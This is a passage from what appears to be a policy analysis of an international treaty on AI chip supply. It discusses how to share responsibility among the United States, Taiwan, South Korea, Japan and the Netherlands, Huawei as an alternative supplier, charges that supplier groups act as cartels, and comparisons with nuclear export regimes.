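An AI treaty could similarly admit "chip-producing entities" through a separate instrument. Taiwan would promise to license exports, admit inspectors and report its output of AI chips. Other parties would treat Taiwan as a member when selling it tools, and disputes would go to arbitration because only states can bring cases before the International Court of Justice. The instrument should state that it does not affect anyone's position on Taiwan's status.

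Scher and colleagues prefer to adapt the arrangement under which Taiwan accepts nuclear inspections, but the council they propose makes that harder. Taiwan would have to let this council, on which China has a veto, decide whether TSMC may receive new machines. It is hard to imagine any government in Taipei agreeing to that. Taiwan would find the proposal more acceptable if the inspectors were neutral and its supply of machines were guaranteed for as long as it complied.

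China might still refuse, since chips matter far more than fish and membership would raise Taiwan's international standing. Taiwan could then declare that it would follow the treaty and write the treaty's requirements into domestic law. Other governments could not enforce the treaty against Taiwan, but they could suspend deliveries of chipmaking tools if it broke that commitment.

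## Dividing responsibility among design, fabrication, tools and memory

A treaty that binds all five chokepoint states, including Taiwan, still has to settle how much each must do and pay. An even split would be hard to defend, because the five sell different things at different times and know different amounts about who ends up with the chips.

### Who supplies Nvidia's newest chip

Nvidia's newest AI chip is Rubin. At the start of December 2026, Nvidia was shipping more than 1,000 racks a month, each with 72 Rubin chips, according to *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* (박, 2026). Each chip carries eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so 1,000 racks need 576,000 stacks. The South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix are among the suppliers.

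Analysts know more about what the previous generation costs to make. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* breaks the cost into $2,900 for memory, $1,100 for packaging, $900 for the processor itself, about $1,000 for components ruined when packaging fails, and the rest for minor parts. Nvidia sells the chip for $30,000 to $40,000. At $35,000, it keeps $28,600, or 82 per cent, before paying for research, software and staff.

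The table lists these prices alongside Rubin's main suppliers. Nvidia's market share comes from American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, and TSMC's position from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*. The replacement times are rough judgements of how long a well-funded rival would need to take over most of the work.

| Step | Main suppliers | Share of world supply | Share of B200 price | Time to replace |
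|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia (US) | 67% of AI computing capacity, late 2025 | 82% | After 2030 for a Chinese rival |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence (US) | Well over half | Part of Nvidia's costs | Several years |
| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) | Vast majority at 3 and 5 nanometres | 3% | Four years or more |
| EUV lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | All | Under 0.1%, within fabrication | 2030 or later |
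| Light-sensitive chemicals | Several Japanese firms | Roughly 90% | Small, within fabrication | Several years |
| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | South Korea about 80% in mid-2025 | 8% | Two to four years |
| Packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) | Nearly all of the type Nvidia uses | 3% | One to three years |

TSMC took more than three years to get its first Arizona factory from groundbreaking to volume production, and a less experienced company would need longer. The table also leaves out most of the other machines in a chip factory. Across all chipmaking tools, the United States produced 41 per cent of the value added in 2024, and Europe and Japan produced 24 per cent each.

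### Profit earned

One way to divide responsibility is to assign most of it to the states whose companies earn the most from AI chips, on the principle that whoever gains from a risk should bear its costs. The United States would then bear nearly all the responsibility. *엔비디아 '루빈' 전환에 삼성·하닉 성장 기회…중국 규제는 변수* (권, 2026) reports that Nvidia's revenue in the three months to October 2026 was $115.8 billion, twice that of a year earlier. Even if the $2,900 of memory in a B200 were all profit for the memory makers, they would earn only a tenth of what Nvidia keeps from the chip.

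The Netherlands would carry almost no responsibility. In the earlier illustration, one EUV machine did the lithography for about 17 million H100-sized processors in ten years. If the machine costs €200 million, ASML earns about €12 per processor, or €24 for a B200, which contains two processors of that size.

Profit is a doubtful measure of a state's fault. Much of Nvidia's profit goes to shareholders abroad, while the US government gets only taxes and tariffs. Prices also change for reasons unrelated to AI risk. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52 per cent of spending on AI chip components in early 2024 to 63 per cent in late 2025. Dividing responsibility by profit would have increased South Korea's share because memory became scarce. But if a treaty needs an inspection fund, profit is a sensible basis for contributions, since it shows which industries can afford to pay.

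### Causal contribution: a toy example with the Shapley value

If the chips could not exist without help from each of the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and Japan, then each state can be said to have caused the whole output. Asking whether a state's help was necessary therefore does not rank them. The Shapley value, which the American mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, is one way to divide a joint product in such cases. The members of a group join one at a time, and each gets credit for what it adds on arrival. A member's share is its average credit over every possible order of joining.

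Suppose the five states together produce one unit of AI chips. If any one of the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands or Japan is missing, output falls to zero. Without South Korea, output falls to 0.2, because Micron can still supply some memory. The 0.2 figure is close to Micron's share of the HBM market in mid-2025, but the rest of the example is simplified.

Five states can join in 120 orders. South Korea raises output only when it joins last, because each of the other four states is indispensable. It joins last in 24 orders and raises output from 0.2 to 1 in each, so its share is 24/120 × 0.8 = 0.16.

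The United States also arrives last in 24 of the 120 orders and adds the whole unit in each, which contributes 24/120 × 1 = 0.20 to its share. In six more orders it arrives fourth and South Korea fifth. There it raises output from zero to 0.2, which contributes 6/120 × 0.2 = 0.01. Its share is therefore 0.21. Taiwan, the Netherlands and Japan each get 0.21 by the same calculation, and the five shares add up to 1.

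If output without South Korea is *r*, South Korea's share is (1 − *r*)/5 and each of the others gets (4 + *r*)/20.

| Output without South Korea | South Korea's share | Share of each other state |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 20% | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| 40% | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.24 |

The 40 per cent row is plausible. Li (2026) reports in *Nvidia tests leaner Rubin Ultra memory designs* that Nvidia is testing versions of its next chip, Rubin Ultra, with much less memory because HBM is so scarce. If each chip needed half as much, Micron's memory could supply twice as many chips, though they would be worse at some tasks.

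The shares also depend on an arbitrary choice about whom to count. The United States contributes chip design, design software and many of the tools, but it gets only one share because it is counted as a single state. If the seven steps were counted separately (those three, plus TSMC's fabrication, ASML's lithography, Japanese materials and Korean memory), each indispensable step would get about 0.15, and the American total would rise from 0.21 to 0.44.

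Adding the laboratory that trains a dangerous model to the original five exposes a worse problem. The laboratory is also indispensable, so it gets 0.17, the same as the Netherlands. The Shapley value measures contribution, not fault, so it should not be used to apportion blame. It could help divide the cost of a shared inspectorate. With a budget of $100 million, South Korea would pay $16 million and the other four $21 million each. The Dutch would object to paying as much as a country whose economy is more than twenty times larger.

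### Power to block production

A state's causal contribution includes what it has already supplied, but its power to block covers only what it can still withhold. An EUV machine that ASML delivered in 2022 contributes to chips made in 2026, but the Dutch government can no longer block its export. It could cut off parts and servicing, though this would take longer to reduce output.

States that can block AI chip production also differ in how much else they would disrupt by doing so. Epoch AI finds that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90 per cent of the world's HBM and of TSMC's advanced packaging in 2025, but only about 12 per cent of TSMC's most advanced processors. Stopping the lithography machines would therefore mostly affect phones, laptops and other products. South Korea could cut AI chip production within months by withholding HBM, as could Taiwan by stopping packaging,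 and either step would spare most other buyers. South Korea therefore has one of the most precise ways to stop production, even though it has the smallest share in the toy example.

Japan's materials give it leverage that is blunt but works quickly, because factories use up chemicals continuously. In 2019, during a political dispute, Japan tightened controls on exports of light-sensitive chemicals and two other chipmaking materials to South Korea. South Korean factories kept running, partly because Japan went on approving shipments, but the threat to supply led the South Korean government to begin paying for domestic alternatives.

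The United States has the most power to block supply, since it can refuse licences for Nvidia's chips and for many foreign goods. Officials can apply the foreign direct product rule to particular firms without input from Congress, as Steinfeld notes in *Chips, China and Choke Points*.

### Knowledge of the final user

Nvidia knows much more than ASML does about who will use an AI chip. ASML might deliver a machine in 2024 that TSMC uses to make a Rubin processor in 2026. In 2028, a Brazilian cloud company might rent that processor to a developer, who trains a model that nobody had planned in 2024. ASML would have known only that TSMC was the buyer of the machine. SK Hynix usually knows which chip designer will use its memory, but not who will buy the finished chip.

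Nvidia deals with server makers and large cloud companies, and its staff visit some data centres. According to *NVIDIA Establishes Export Control Committee Following Jensen Huang Resignation* (Bonifacic, 2026), the company created an export control committee in November 2026, to which its existing trade compliance team will report. Server makers, many of them Taiwanese, also know where they ship. Cloud companies know the most about their tenants, so the state where a data centre operates may know more than any chip supplier.

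A rule on supplier responsibility should cover what a supplier could have learned by reasonable inquiry, because a rule based only on actual knowledge would reward companies for not asking. McGuire reports in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that TSMC made nearly three million processor dies for Huawei's Ascend AI chips in 2023 and 2024, despite US controls. Epoch AI reports that Huawei bought wafers through an intermediary. A factory that makes chips on that scale has good reason to find out who designed them.

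The four rules rank the states differently. The judgements about power and knowledge are approximate.

| State | Earnings per chip | Toy causal share | Power to block within a year | Knowledge of final user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Highest | 0.21 | Highest | Highest |
| Taiwan | Third | 0.21 | High | Moderate |
| South Korea | Second | 0.16 | High, mostly affecting AI | Low |
| Japan | Low | 0.21 | High, affecting all advanced chips | Low |
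| Netherlands | Low | 0.21 | Limited to parts, servicing and new machines | Very low |

A treaty could use a different one of these rules for each duty, basing payments on profit, the duty to suspend supplies on blocking power, and the duty to identify users on knowledge. The Netherlands would then pay little and would not have to trace processors, but it would have to check the factories that buy ASML's machines. The United States would have the heaviest duty of each kind.

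### Would someone else supply the chips?

Suppliers often defend a sale by arguing that the buyer would otherwise have bought from a competitor. A Dutch judge rejected this defence in the van Anraat case, but it could still defeat a claim for compensation under the no-harm rule. For AI chips, the most likely alternative supplier is Huawei.

Huawei cannot come close to replacing Nvidia worldwide. Epoch AI expects it to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also weaker. Its output would equal about 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's about 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power. In December 2025 McGuire, who wants to keep US controls, put the figure for 2026 at 4 per cent even on assumptions very generous to Huawei.

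Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen to zero. Huawei has therefore taken over much of Nvidia's business in China, although it cannot provide comparable computing power.

The chips are also harder to use for training. Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950DT, does about half as many calculations per second as Nvidia's 2022 H100. The Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips but could not complete the run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. DeepSeek's V4, released in April 2026, reportedly used Huawei chips for part of its training. Cunningham points out in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* that training has several stages and that Huawei did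 not specify which one used its chips. It may not have been the first stage, which is the most expensive.

Many of the substitutes also come from the suppliers who invoke the defence. A teardown of Huawei's leading chip of 2025 found processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Epoch AI estimates that of the 1.5 million chips Huawei will make in 2026, about 510,000 will depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM, 240,000 will use Chinese HBM and 750,000 will use slower memory. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's until 2028. South Korea therefore has the weakest claim that China could get the same thing elsewhere, although its share of responsibility was the smallest in the toy example.

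The defence is stronger for a single buyer. Suppose the United States refuses to let a foreign government buy 10,000 H100s, enough to reach 10^25 operations in about a month. The government could try to buy 20,000 of Huawei's best chips instead. That is little more than 1 per cent of the chips Huawei will make in 2026, and Beijing might approve the sale for diplomatic reasons. The American refusal would cause some delay and extra engineering work but might not prevent the training run. Refusing an order for a million H100s would have a much greater effect, because Huawei could not fill it.

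China's progress in chipmaking tools does not yet strengthen the defence. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Builds EUV Prototype Using Older ASML Components, Eyes 2028 Chipmaking* (2025) cites a Reuters report that the Chinese government wants working chips from its EUV prototype by 2028, though 2030 is more realistic. According to *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026), a Shanghai start-up showed a 15-watt EUV light source in October 2026 that is three to five years from mass production. Tom's Hardware reports that a group in Harbin has reached about 100 watts and that ASML's machines run at about 600.

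China is further ahead with deep ultraviolet machines, which print coarser patterns. But *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the leading Chinese model uses German Zeiss lenses of a kind sold only to ASML. Germany and the Netherlands could hardly excuse an export to China by pointing to a rival machine that contains their own suppliers' parts.

The defence may become more convincing in the 2030s. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, on optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production. That would be less than a fifth of what Nvidia is expected to make in 2028, but plenty for a buyer whom other suppliers had refused. Egan warns in *Global Compute and National Security* (2025) that refusals may speed up this growth, but a supplier has to weigh that risk against the years of delay a refusal brings.

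Supplier states also compete with each other. Huawei plans to stack layers of processor circuits because it cannot print smaller ones without EUV. American controls cover Lam Research's tools for etching connections through the silicon, but Tokyo Electron's equivalent is uncontrolled, according to Epoch AI. The Dutch company Besi's machines for bonding the layers together are also uncontrolled, and China's share of Besi's sales rose from about 27 per cent in early 2025 to 45 per cent by the end of the year. If Japan and the United States each excused their sales by pointing to the other's companies, neither would ever be responsible. They can remove this excuse by agreeing to refuse the same buyers, so a state that has turned down such an agreement should not be excused on these grounds.

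### South Korea and the American veto

Since December 2024, SK Hynix has generally needed an American licence to sell high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to Chinese chip designers, so the United States can block a sale even if South Korea approves of it. South Korea can also forbid a sale that the United States has licensed, because the licence permits the sale but does not require it. Both governments should therefore answer for a dangerous sale that both allowed. South Korea could rely on an American check of the buyer if it had reason to think the check was competent. If American officials knew of a danger and concealed it from the South Korean government, they would bear most of the responsibility.

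American power reduces South Korea's responsibility more when South Korea wants to be stricter than the United States. South Korean officials might, for example, think an American laboratory is about to train an unsafe model and consider withholding HBM from Nvidia until the laboratory accepts inspections. They have the formal power to do this, but the United States could retaliate against South Korean memory factories in China, which depend on American tools.

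Samsung has a large factory in Xi'an, and SK Hynix has factories in Wuxi and Dalian. The American rule of October 2022 provided for case-by-case licences for foreign-owned plants in China, as Steinfeld explains. In 2023 BIS gave the two companies standing permission to import tools, but in August 2025 it announced that it would withdraw this permission at the end of the year. It then approved shipments for 2026 only, so the companies have to seek approval again for 2027. They have little recourse if BIS refuses, because it hears appeals against its own licence denials and American judges usually defer to the government on national security.

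This pressure falls well short of coercion in the legal sense, since South Korea could accept the losses and act anyway, but it reduces what other states can fairly expect. A government that must risk some of its largest factories to use its blocking power should have a lighter duty to act alone than its market share suggests, and the state making the threat should be responsible for the difference. American Action Forum describes a bill in Congress, the MATCH Act, that would extend US authority over certain foreign-made products that rely on American technology.

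A treaty could give South Korea more freedom by forbidding parties to punish one another for a refusal made under its terms. The most useful form of that promise for South Korea would be multi-year American licences for its existing plants in China, which BIS could withdraw only if the plants themselves breached them.

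## Are supplier groups discriminatory cartels?

If the chip-supplying states agreed to refuse the same buyers, those buyers might call them a *cartel*, a group of sellers who restrict supply together to raise prices or hold back rivals. Developing countries have made similar accusations against groups of exporting states for decades. They say the members write rules for other countries without consulting them, protect their own lead in technology, and justify both as security measures.

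### What the treaties promised buyers

States that joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) without nuclear weapons gave up the option of building them and expected civilian technology in return. Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and promises the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. The Non-Aligned Movement (2026), a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, says suppliers have not kept this promise. In May, Indonesia delivered the movement's statement at a conference on the treaty, criticising "non inclusive and targeted export control regimes" for placing undue restrictions on developing countries.

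The movement accepts supply controls in principle and wants a complete ban on nuclear sales to states that have neither joined the treaty nor accepted safeguards. But in a second statement that day, it argued that once a party has its whole programme under inspection, any further restriction goes against the treaty's "letter and spirit". On that view, the Nuclear Suppliers Group may insist on safeguards, but it may not tell its members to be reluctant to sell enrichment plants.

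Suppliers can best answer the charge of discrimination by citing Iraq, which joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, admitted inspectors and secretly worked on a bomb. Article IV also ties the right to peaceful energy to the promise not to acquire weapons, so a supplier may consider more than whether a buyer has signed. Suppliers have a harder time defending a permanent reluctance to supply countries with spotless records, especially since it protects the few existing sellers of enriched fuel from competition.

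Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention contains a similar promise about chemicals. Parties may not keep restrictions among themselves that hamper peaceful trade and are incompatible with their obligations under the convention. Iran, Cuba and other non-aligned states have long argued that the Australia Group's controls breach this article. In 1992, shortly before the convention opened for signature, the group's members undertook to review their controls, aiming to remove them for parties that fully complied, but the controls are still in place more than thirty years later. Members reply that they refuse few sales and that licensing helps them keep their own promise never to assist a chemical weapons programme. That justifies checking a sale to another party, but it does not explain why a country that has passed every inspection cannot earn an exemption.

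### The exemption for India

At American urging, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its full-scope safeguards rule in September 2008, although India was still outside the NPT and its 1974 test had led suppliers to form the group. In return, India promised to separate its civilian reactors from its military ones, put 14 of its 22 power reactors under inspection, continue its moratorium on nuclear tests, and follow the group's export guidelines. Ireland, New Zealand, Austria and several other members resisted before joining the consensus.

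Critics of supplier groups cite the exemption because India received civilian technology without giving up its weapons, a condition every other buyer had met. They add that imported fuel can help a weapons programme indirectly. Suppose a country mines 400 tonnes of uranium a year and its power reactors use 350, leaving 50 for bombs. If foreign suppliers fuel the reactors, all 400 tonnes become available for bombs, even if inspectors account for all the imported fuel.

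Defenders of supplier groups cite India's exemption too. It let inspectors into reactors they could not previously enter and brought India, which can export nuclear technology, under common rules. India had complained for decades that such groups denied it technology, but in 2016 it applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group. China has opposed its membership, arguing that members must belong to the NPT.

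The critics have the stronger argument on fairness, whatever the exemption did for safety. The group exempted one named country instead of setting conditions that others could meet. Pakistan, which also has nuclear weapons outside the treaty, asked for the same treatment and did not get it. The American decision to allow H200 sales to China raises the same problems of fairness and safety. It was an exception for one buyer, and if Chinese internet companies do their commercial work on imported H200s, more of Huawei's chips are available to the army.

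### Country tiers and controls inside chips

Shivam Kumar, an Indian law student, makes this charge against American chip controls in *Rationed Intelligence* (2026), an essay on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog. He mainly criticizes the three country tiers of the AI Diffusion Rule. He argues that the United States reproduced the hierarchy of the NPT by ranking most countries without negotiating with them or giving them a way to appeal.

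The comparison with the NPT makes the Diffusion Rule look fairer than it was, because states chose to join the treaty and got something in return. The legal argument is weaker than the political one. It relies on the sovereign equality of states and on the right to development, which the UN General Assembly declared in 1986. But sovereign equality gives states equal legal standing, not equal access to other countries' goods, and the declaration is not binding. The United States has also repealed the rule's tiers. In November 2026 it imposed a licence requirement on chips for Malaysia, Brazil and three other countries. That requirement at least has a stated reason, the risk of diversion, though the five governments had no more say in it than in the tiers.

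Some middle-tier countries were bothered more by their status than by the caps. According to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed*, India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates objected to the idea that they had to stay at least a generation behind the leading technology.

In *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls*, Vipra attacks proposals to build controls into chips so that someone other than the owner could monitor them or shut them down. She expects *function creep*, the gradual use of a tool beyond its original purpose. A government could use controls meant for stopping dangerous training runs to stop a foreign company that competes with a favoured American one. Supporters say that such chips would let rival countries verify an agreement, but Vipra replies that buyers could not check whether the United States was also making chips without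 the controls, or had kept a hidden way into everyone else's.

That objection is serious for any scheme in which the supplier holds the keys, but less so for simple location checks. Vipra also warns that restrictions encourage other countries to build their own chips, citing the interest of India, China and the European Union in RISC-V, an open standard for processor design. Such chips would weaken the suppliers' control, though building a factory takes far longer than adopting a design standard.

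### Pax Silica

In December 2025 the US State Department launched Pax Silica, a coalition for securing the supply chains behind AI, from minerals to data centres. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts 24 countries, the European Union and Taiwan. Taiwan's position is less formal. It attended the June 2026 summit but had not signed the declaration, according to TechNews' *台出席矽盛世峰會，美國務院：台灣是 AI 革命要角* (2026).

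The Pax Silica coalition does not fix prices or decide export licences, so it is not a cartel in the usual sense. *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), a report in Chinese state media, says the European Commission confirmed that the coalition's declaration is not legally binding. It also quotes French critics who call the coalition an attempt to "colonize Europe".

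The Atlantic Council finds that the United States has chosen the coalition's members for what they can contribute. Japan and South Korea make chips, Australia has minerals, and Qatar and the United Arab Emirates have energy and money. Bean, who supports the coalition, describes its purpose as sustaining American technological leadership. Choosing members this way may be good industrial policy, but membership is not evidence that a country supervises its AI developers. The coalition may admit a careless government because it has a large investment fund and leave out a careful one that has nothing to sell.

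Membership does not protect the smaller suppliers either. *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the Dutch trade minister signed the declaration in Washington in June. That same week, the Dutch government was lobbying there against a bill that would let the United States block some of ASML's sales to China.

### Chip controls at the World Trade Organization

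In December 2022, China began a complaint at the World Trade Organization (WTO) about American chip controls by requesting consultations. According to Vipra's summary, China accused the United States of using controls meant for security to keep its commercial lead. The WTO's main agreement on goods generally forbids members to restrict exports through bans or licences, and requires them to treat one another equally. When Kumar wrote in June 2026, no WTO dispute panel had applied these rules to AI chip controls.

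The United States would rely on the security exception in Article XXI. It lets a member take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances. These include trade in goods that directly or indirectly supplies a military establishment, and a war or "other emergency in international relations". The United States has long maintained that each government alone judges whether the exception applies.

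A panel rejected that view in 2019, in *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit*. Russia had restricted Ukrainian trucks and trains that crossed its territory on the way to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. The panel held that it must decide for itself whether an emergency exists. A government may then choose which security interests to protect, as long as it acts in good faith and its measure is a plausible way of protecting them. Russia won because its relations with Ukraine had been close to war since 2014 and the restrictions were obviously connected to that conflict.

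The same reasoning would protect some chip controls better than others. If the United States refused to sell AI chips to a Chinese university that designs missiles, a panel would probably accept the military connection. The Diffusion Rule's cap on sales to Portugal would have been much harder to defend, since Portugal is an American ally and there is no emergency in relations between the two countries. The United States would have had to argue that Portuguese buyers might pass the chips on to China. A panel might also doubt that it is essential to block sales of H200s to a Chinese buyer if the United States would allow them in return for a quarter of the price.

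China could win its WTO complaint about chips and still gain little. On 9 December 2022, days before China filed it, panels ruled that American tariffs on steel and aluminium did not qualify for the exception. The United States appealed to the Appellate Body, which has had no judges since 2020, so the rulings never took effect. Middle-tier countries can also complain to the WTO but cannot expect a remedy, so Kumar exaggerates slightly when he writes that they have no forum in which to contest their classification.

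### China's proposed controls on AI technology

China is preparing controls of its own. On 16 October 2026, its Ministry of Commerce (2026) and science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to their list of prohibited and restricted exports. Of these, 23 concern AI, including large models, AI agents and computing clusters. The public could comment until 15 November. Exporters must register certain transfers in advance until the final list takes effect.

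China's restrictions would cover a large model's core technology if the model took at least 10^26 operations to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) or ranks among the world's ten best, according to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026). The first threshold matches the one the United States used when it briefly controlled model weights. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (Global Times, 2026) reports that China would also restrict design technology for some advanced AI chips.

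Foreign customers could still use restricted models over the internet. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would apply if a company installed such a model abroad, and that technology already published in open-source releases or academic papers would be exempt.

The commerce ministry's spokesperson justified the proposed controls much as American officials justify theirs, saying that the controls follow international practice, do not target any country and should prevent misuse and loss of control. The ministry also promised easier exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025, so those members would form a favoured tier.

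Some of the technologies are plainly dangerous, such as AI that writes and alters malicious software. Other parts of the proposal look more like commercial rivalry. A model ranked tenth would drop out of the top-ten category when a competitor overtook it, even though it would be just as dangerous as before. Cui Fan, a trade professor quoted in Global Times, says the list protects China's economic and technological interests and stops others from "cherry-picking" its best work.

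In January 2025 the same ministry had objected that the Diffusion Rule would hurt companies around the world, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US new AI export control rules* (2025). The ministry's change of position does not prove the earlier complaint wrong, since both governments may be protecting their own industries. But China will find it harder to argue that export controls on AI are illegitimate in themselves. It could more consistently argue for common limits on how governments use them.

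### How suppliers answer the charge

Suppliers can first reply that no general rule of international law requires a state to sell. Kumar accepts that states may control what leaves their territory. This reply has two limits. States have promised access to some goods by treaty, as they did in the NPT. The right to withhold one's own goods also does not extend to blocking someone else's sale, so the reply supports a Dutch decision about an ASML machine much better than an American decision about a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan.

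Suppliers can also point to the harm that followed when they did not refuse a sale, as with the ingredients for Iraq's mustard gas. If refusing can prevent harm on that scale, the buyer's lack of consent is a weak objection. But this argument depends on evidence of danger, and suppliers have plenty for nerve gas, some for AI-assisted cyberattacks and very little for a particular company's future models.

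Members of a commercial cartel earn more by selling less, whereas ASML loses the order when the Dutch government refuses a Chinese buyer. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea also have no leading AI developers that would gain from a rival's shortage of chips. The United States does have such developers, and they benefit when foreign competitors lack computing power, so it is more reasonable to suspect a commercial motive there than in the other three countries.

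### From CoCom to Wassenaar

In 1949 the United States and its allies secretly agreed to coordinate their restrictions on exports to communist countries. They worked through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, which had no treaty and included none of the countries it restricted. Its lists covered weapons, nuclear goods and civilian technology such as computers. Every member had to agree before another could sell a listed item as an exception.

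Members of CoCom, the Western export-control group during the Cold War, suspected one another of using its rules for commercial advantage. European governments complained that American officials delayed European companies' applications while allowing similar American exports. They pointed out that President Carter had reversed a decision to stop the American firm Sperry-Univac from selling a computer to the Soviet Union. Enforcement was also weak. Between 1982 and 1984, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway supplied the Soviet Union with equipment for milling propellers. The United States said this equipment made Soviet submarines quieter.

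CoCom closed in 1994, and the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it two years later. Kumar treats the change as evidence that reform is possible. The new arrangement published its control lists, no longer targeted a declared enemy, and admitted Russia, the main successor to the Soviet Union, which CoCom had existed to restrict.

Supporters of small, closed groups can draw the opposite lesson. Members of Wassenaar lost the power to veto each other's sales, and since 2022 Russia has used the consensus rule to block new entries for chips. Western governments also opened the system only after the Cold War had ended and they had less to fear from Russia. They may not do the same for China while the rivalry over AI continues.

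A regime could apply both lessons by letting buyers and rivals help write the criteria and see the lists, without letting any one of them block an update. For example, a two-thirds vote on new list entries would have let Wassenaar's other 41 members overrule Russia.

### A test for safety regimes

Kumar asks for a public basis for classifying countries, a role for the countries concerned and a way to review decisions. The non-aligned states' complaints add two demands, that suppliers accept the rules they impose and that buyers who comply get the goods. Outsiders can check whether all five are met without guessing at motives. The table applies the five demands to the Nuclear Suppliers Group and to American chip controls, including the Dutch and Japanese controls aligned with them, as they stood in early December 2026.

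| Question | Nuclear Suppliers Group | US-led chip controls |
|---|---|---|
| Can states that meet written conditions join? | Partly. Has 48 members, including rivals, but any one can block an applicant | No. Allies negotiate with Washington separately |
| Are the lists and grounds for refusal public? | Yes | Mostly, but the aims mix safety with trade and rivalry |
| Can a refused buyer get an independent review? | No | No. BIS hears appeals against its own refusals |
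| Do suppliers accept the same duties? | Partly. Members give the same assurances when they buy, but five may keep nuclear weapons | No. American data-centre companies get exemptions |
| Do buyers who comply get access? | Usually, except for the most sensitive plants | Unreliably. The conditions have changed three times in two years |

The Nuclear Suppliers Group appears to be a safety regime with real faults. Its clearest strength is that it publishes its guidelines. In 1995 the parties to the NPT, buyers among them, called for transparency in export controls through "dialogue and cooperation among all interested States party" (Zangger Committee, 2026). Its clearest failure is that nobody outside the group hears an appeal from a refused buyer. The exemption for India also counts against it on the last question, because the group waived its rule for a buyer that had not complied.

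The chip controls do much worse than the nuclear group, though the comparison is slightly unfair because the nuclear group has had half a century to develop and can rely on a treaty and an inspectorate, neither of which exists for AI. A government facing a new danger may have to act before it can agree on criteria with anyone. That excuses the lack of an international review body, but not the exemption of American data-centre companies from the November licence requirement.

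The United States could improve its result without waiting for a treaty. The Bureau of Industry and Security could publish what Malaysia, Brazil and the other three countries must do to end the licence requirement it imposed in November, and set a date for reviewing their progress. It could also apply the requirement to every data-centre company in those countries, whoever owns it.
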